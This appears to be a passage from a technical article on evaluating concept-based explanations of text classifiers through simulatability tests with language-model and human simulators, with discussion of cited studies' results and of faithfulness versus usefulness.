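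Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this with a deliberately empty explanation whose only concepts are the class names. With anonymous classes, it beat every real method, scoring on average 2.2 points higher than the sparse autoencoder and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. With real class names, it differed from no explanation by only 0.2 points. A high score in the anonymous test can therefore come entirely from working out which class each anonymous label stands for.

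The study also repeated the original comparison with newer simulators on six datasets, with one classifier per dataset and semi-NMF in place of NMF. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, sparse autoencoders ranked first, ICA and semi-NMF also did better than no explanation, and PCA and SVD were again near the bottom. The methods fell into broadly the same groups as before, but NMF's first place has not been tested on these classifiers.

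With real class names, concepts from the sparse autoencoder generally raised accuracy by only one to three points for Qwen, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4. Word scores and reasons written by a language model helped less or not at all. For Llama-3.1-8B, all three kinds of explanation lowered the average score.

Several results suggest that the simulators relied mainly on their own knowledge:

- On IMDB, they gave the correct label more than 90% of the time when they had only the class names, and also when they had the concepts as well. They matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of reviews, about what someone who ignored the classifier would score.
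- For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder's main concept for "dentist" included "dentistry" and "teeth". SVD's was about professors and scholarship and counted against the class. Both methods had an average score of 71.2%.
- Explicitly instructing the simulator to imitate the classifier, even where it disagreed, generally lowered the score.

On several datasets, the simulators scored above 70% with only a task description and class names. Since half the texts are classifier errors, a simulator must predict at least 40% of those errors to score 70%. It can do this without an explanation if it tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier, or if some of the "correct" labels are wrong. The test therefore needs both classifier errors and a baseline score without the explanation.

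The clearest gains came on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse without help, which left some room for explanations to be useful. All the simulators in the 2026 study had fewer than 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so today's strongest models might use explanations better. But those models are also better at solving the task directly, which makes it easier for them to take that shortcut instead of using the explanation.

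An analyst should report how much the explanation improves the simulator's score, separately for texts the classifier gets right and wrong. It also helps to repeat the test with the concepts' importances shuffled between classes, because if the score hardly changes, the simulator is not using them. If the class names are anonymous, the explanation should also improve the score more than a list of the real names does.

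### Studies with people

Sun and colleagues tested concept explanations on 24 people, using 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Participants first classified the texts without help, then received an explanation of each text and predicted the classifier's output:

| Explanation | Beer reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 78.3% |
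| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

Every method raised participants' accuracy at predicting the classifier, but they could see the explanation while they answered, including each concept's contribution to the classes. They had also already seen each text once. Every method classified between 80% and 90% of these texts correctly, so always giving the correct label would match at most 90% of the outputs. Scores of 95% or more on beer reviews mean that participants also predicted many of the mistakes, probably by reading the answer from the contributions. The study shows that people could follow the displays, but not that they learned to predict the classifier on new texts.

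Studies that withhold explanations in the final phase are less encouraging, although they tested other kinds of explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared five explanation methods and found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. According to a summary in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), none of the five clearly helped people predict a text classifier's output on new examples. Participants had studied 16 examples and found it hard to remember what they had learned.

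Arora and colleagues therefore alternated two training reviews with one test review. Their 173 participants guessed whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake, a task on which people are only about 60% accurate. They then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the opinion of the hotel, watching the output change as they typed. They saw explanations only during training. For a BERT classifier, the results were:

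| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Test reviews whose class participants changed | Average fall in confidence on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Word weights from a linear model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Word weights and lists of typical words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

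No explanation clearly improved people's guesses about the class, but the lists of the 20 most influential words for each class did help people change the classifier's output. A person can edit a review to change its class knowing only that certain words push it towards "fake", but to predict the class they also need to know how all the words in the review add up.

This is encouraging for concept explanations, which also summarise patterns across a class. But the lists contained single words rather than concepts, and each condition had only about 25 participants. A similar test with concepts would show whether readers can use them to edit texts, even if their guesses do not improve.

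### Useful explanations can be wrong

The word lists, the explanation that helped people most, came from a simple linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT's predictions. This model agreed with BERT on 88.2% of a separate set of hotel reviews, but its mechanism is different from BERT's. It adds up a fixed weight for each word, whereas BERT's response to a word depends on its context.

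In the film-review example, suppose the explanation is that the classifier predicts "not negative" whenever an excerpt mentions the cast or crew, and "negative" otherwise. Someone who follows this rule correctly predicts five of the six original outputs, all but e5, although the head does not use "cast and crew". The rule works only because complaints and mentions of the cast or crew rarely occur together in these excerpts. Adding "directed by a newcomer" to a complaint about pace would expose the error, because someone following the rule would expect the output to change to "not negative", and it would not.

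A high score on ordinary texts is evidence that an explanation is useful for texts like those. To find out whether it describes what the classifier uses, we should also have the simulator predict how the classifier's output changes when edits separate ideas that normally occur together.

### Faithful explanations can be too complex

An explanation can also be exact but of no practical help. The full list of weights in a linear head describes that head perfectly, but few people could apply 768 of them to a new review. Arora and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which people could simulate a linear model of property values with two features but not one with eight. A low score from human readers therefore does not prove that the explanation is unfaithful.

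Shortening the explanation may help, but it changes what the analyst is testing. *ConSim* tried sets of up to 500 concepts and often selected very large ones, though its prompts showed only concepts with more than 5% of the importance for at least one class. The full set may reproduce nearly every decision while the few concepts shown reproduce far fewer. The analyst should measure recovery accuracy again using only the concepts shown, so that the faithfulness and usefulness results apply to the same explanation.
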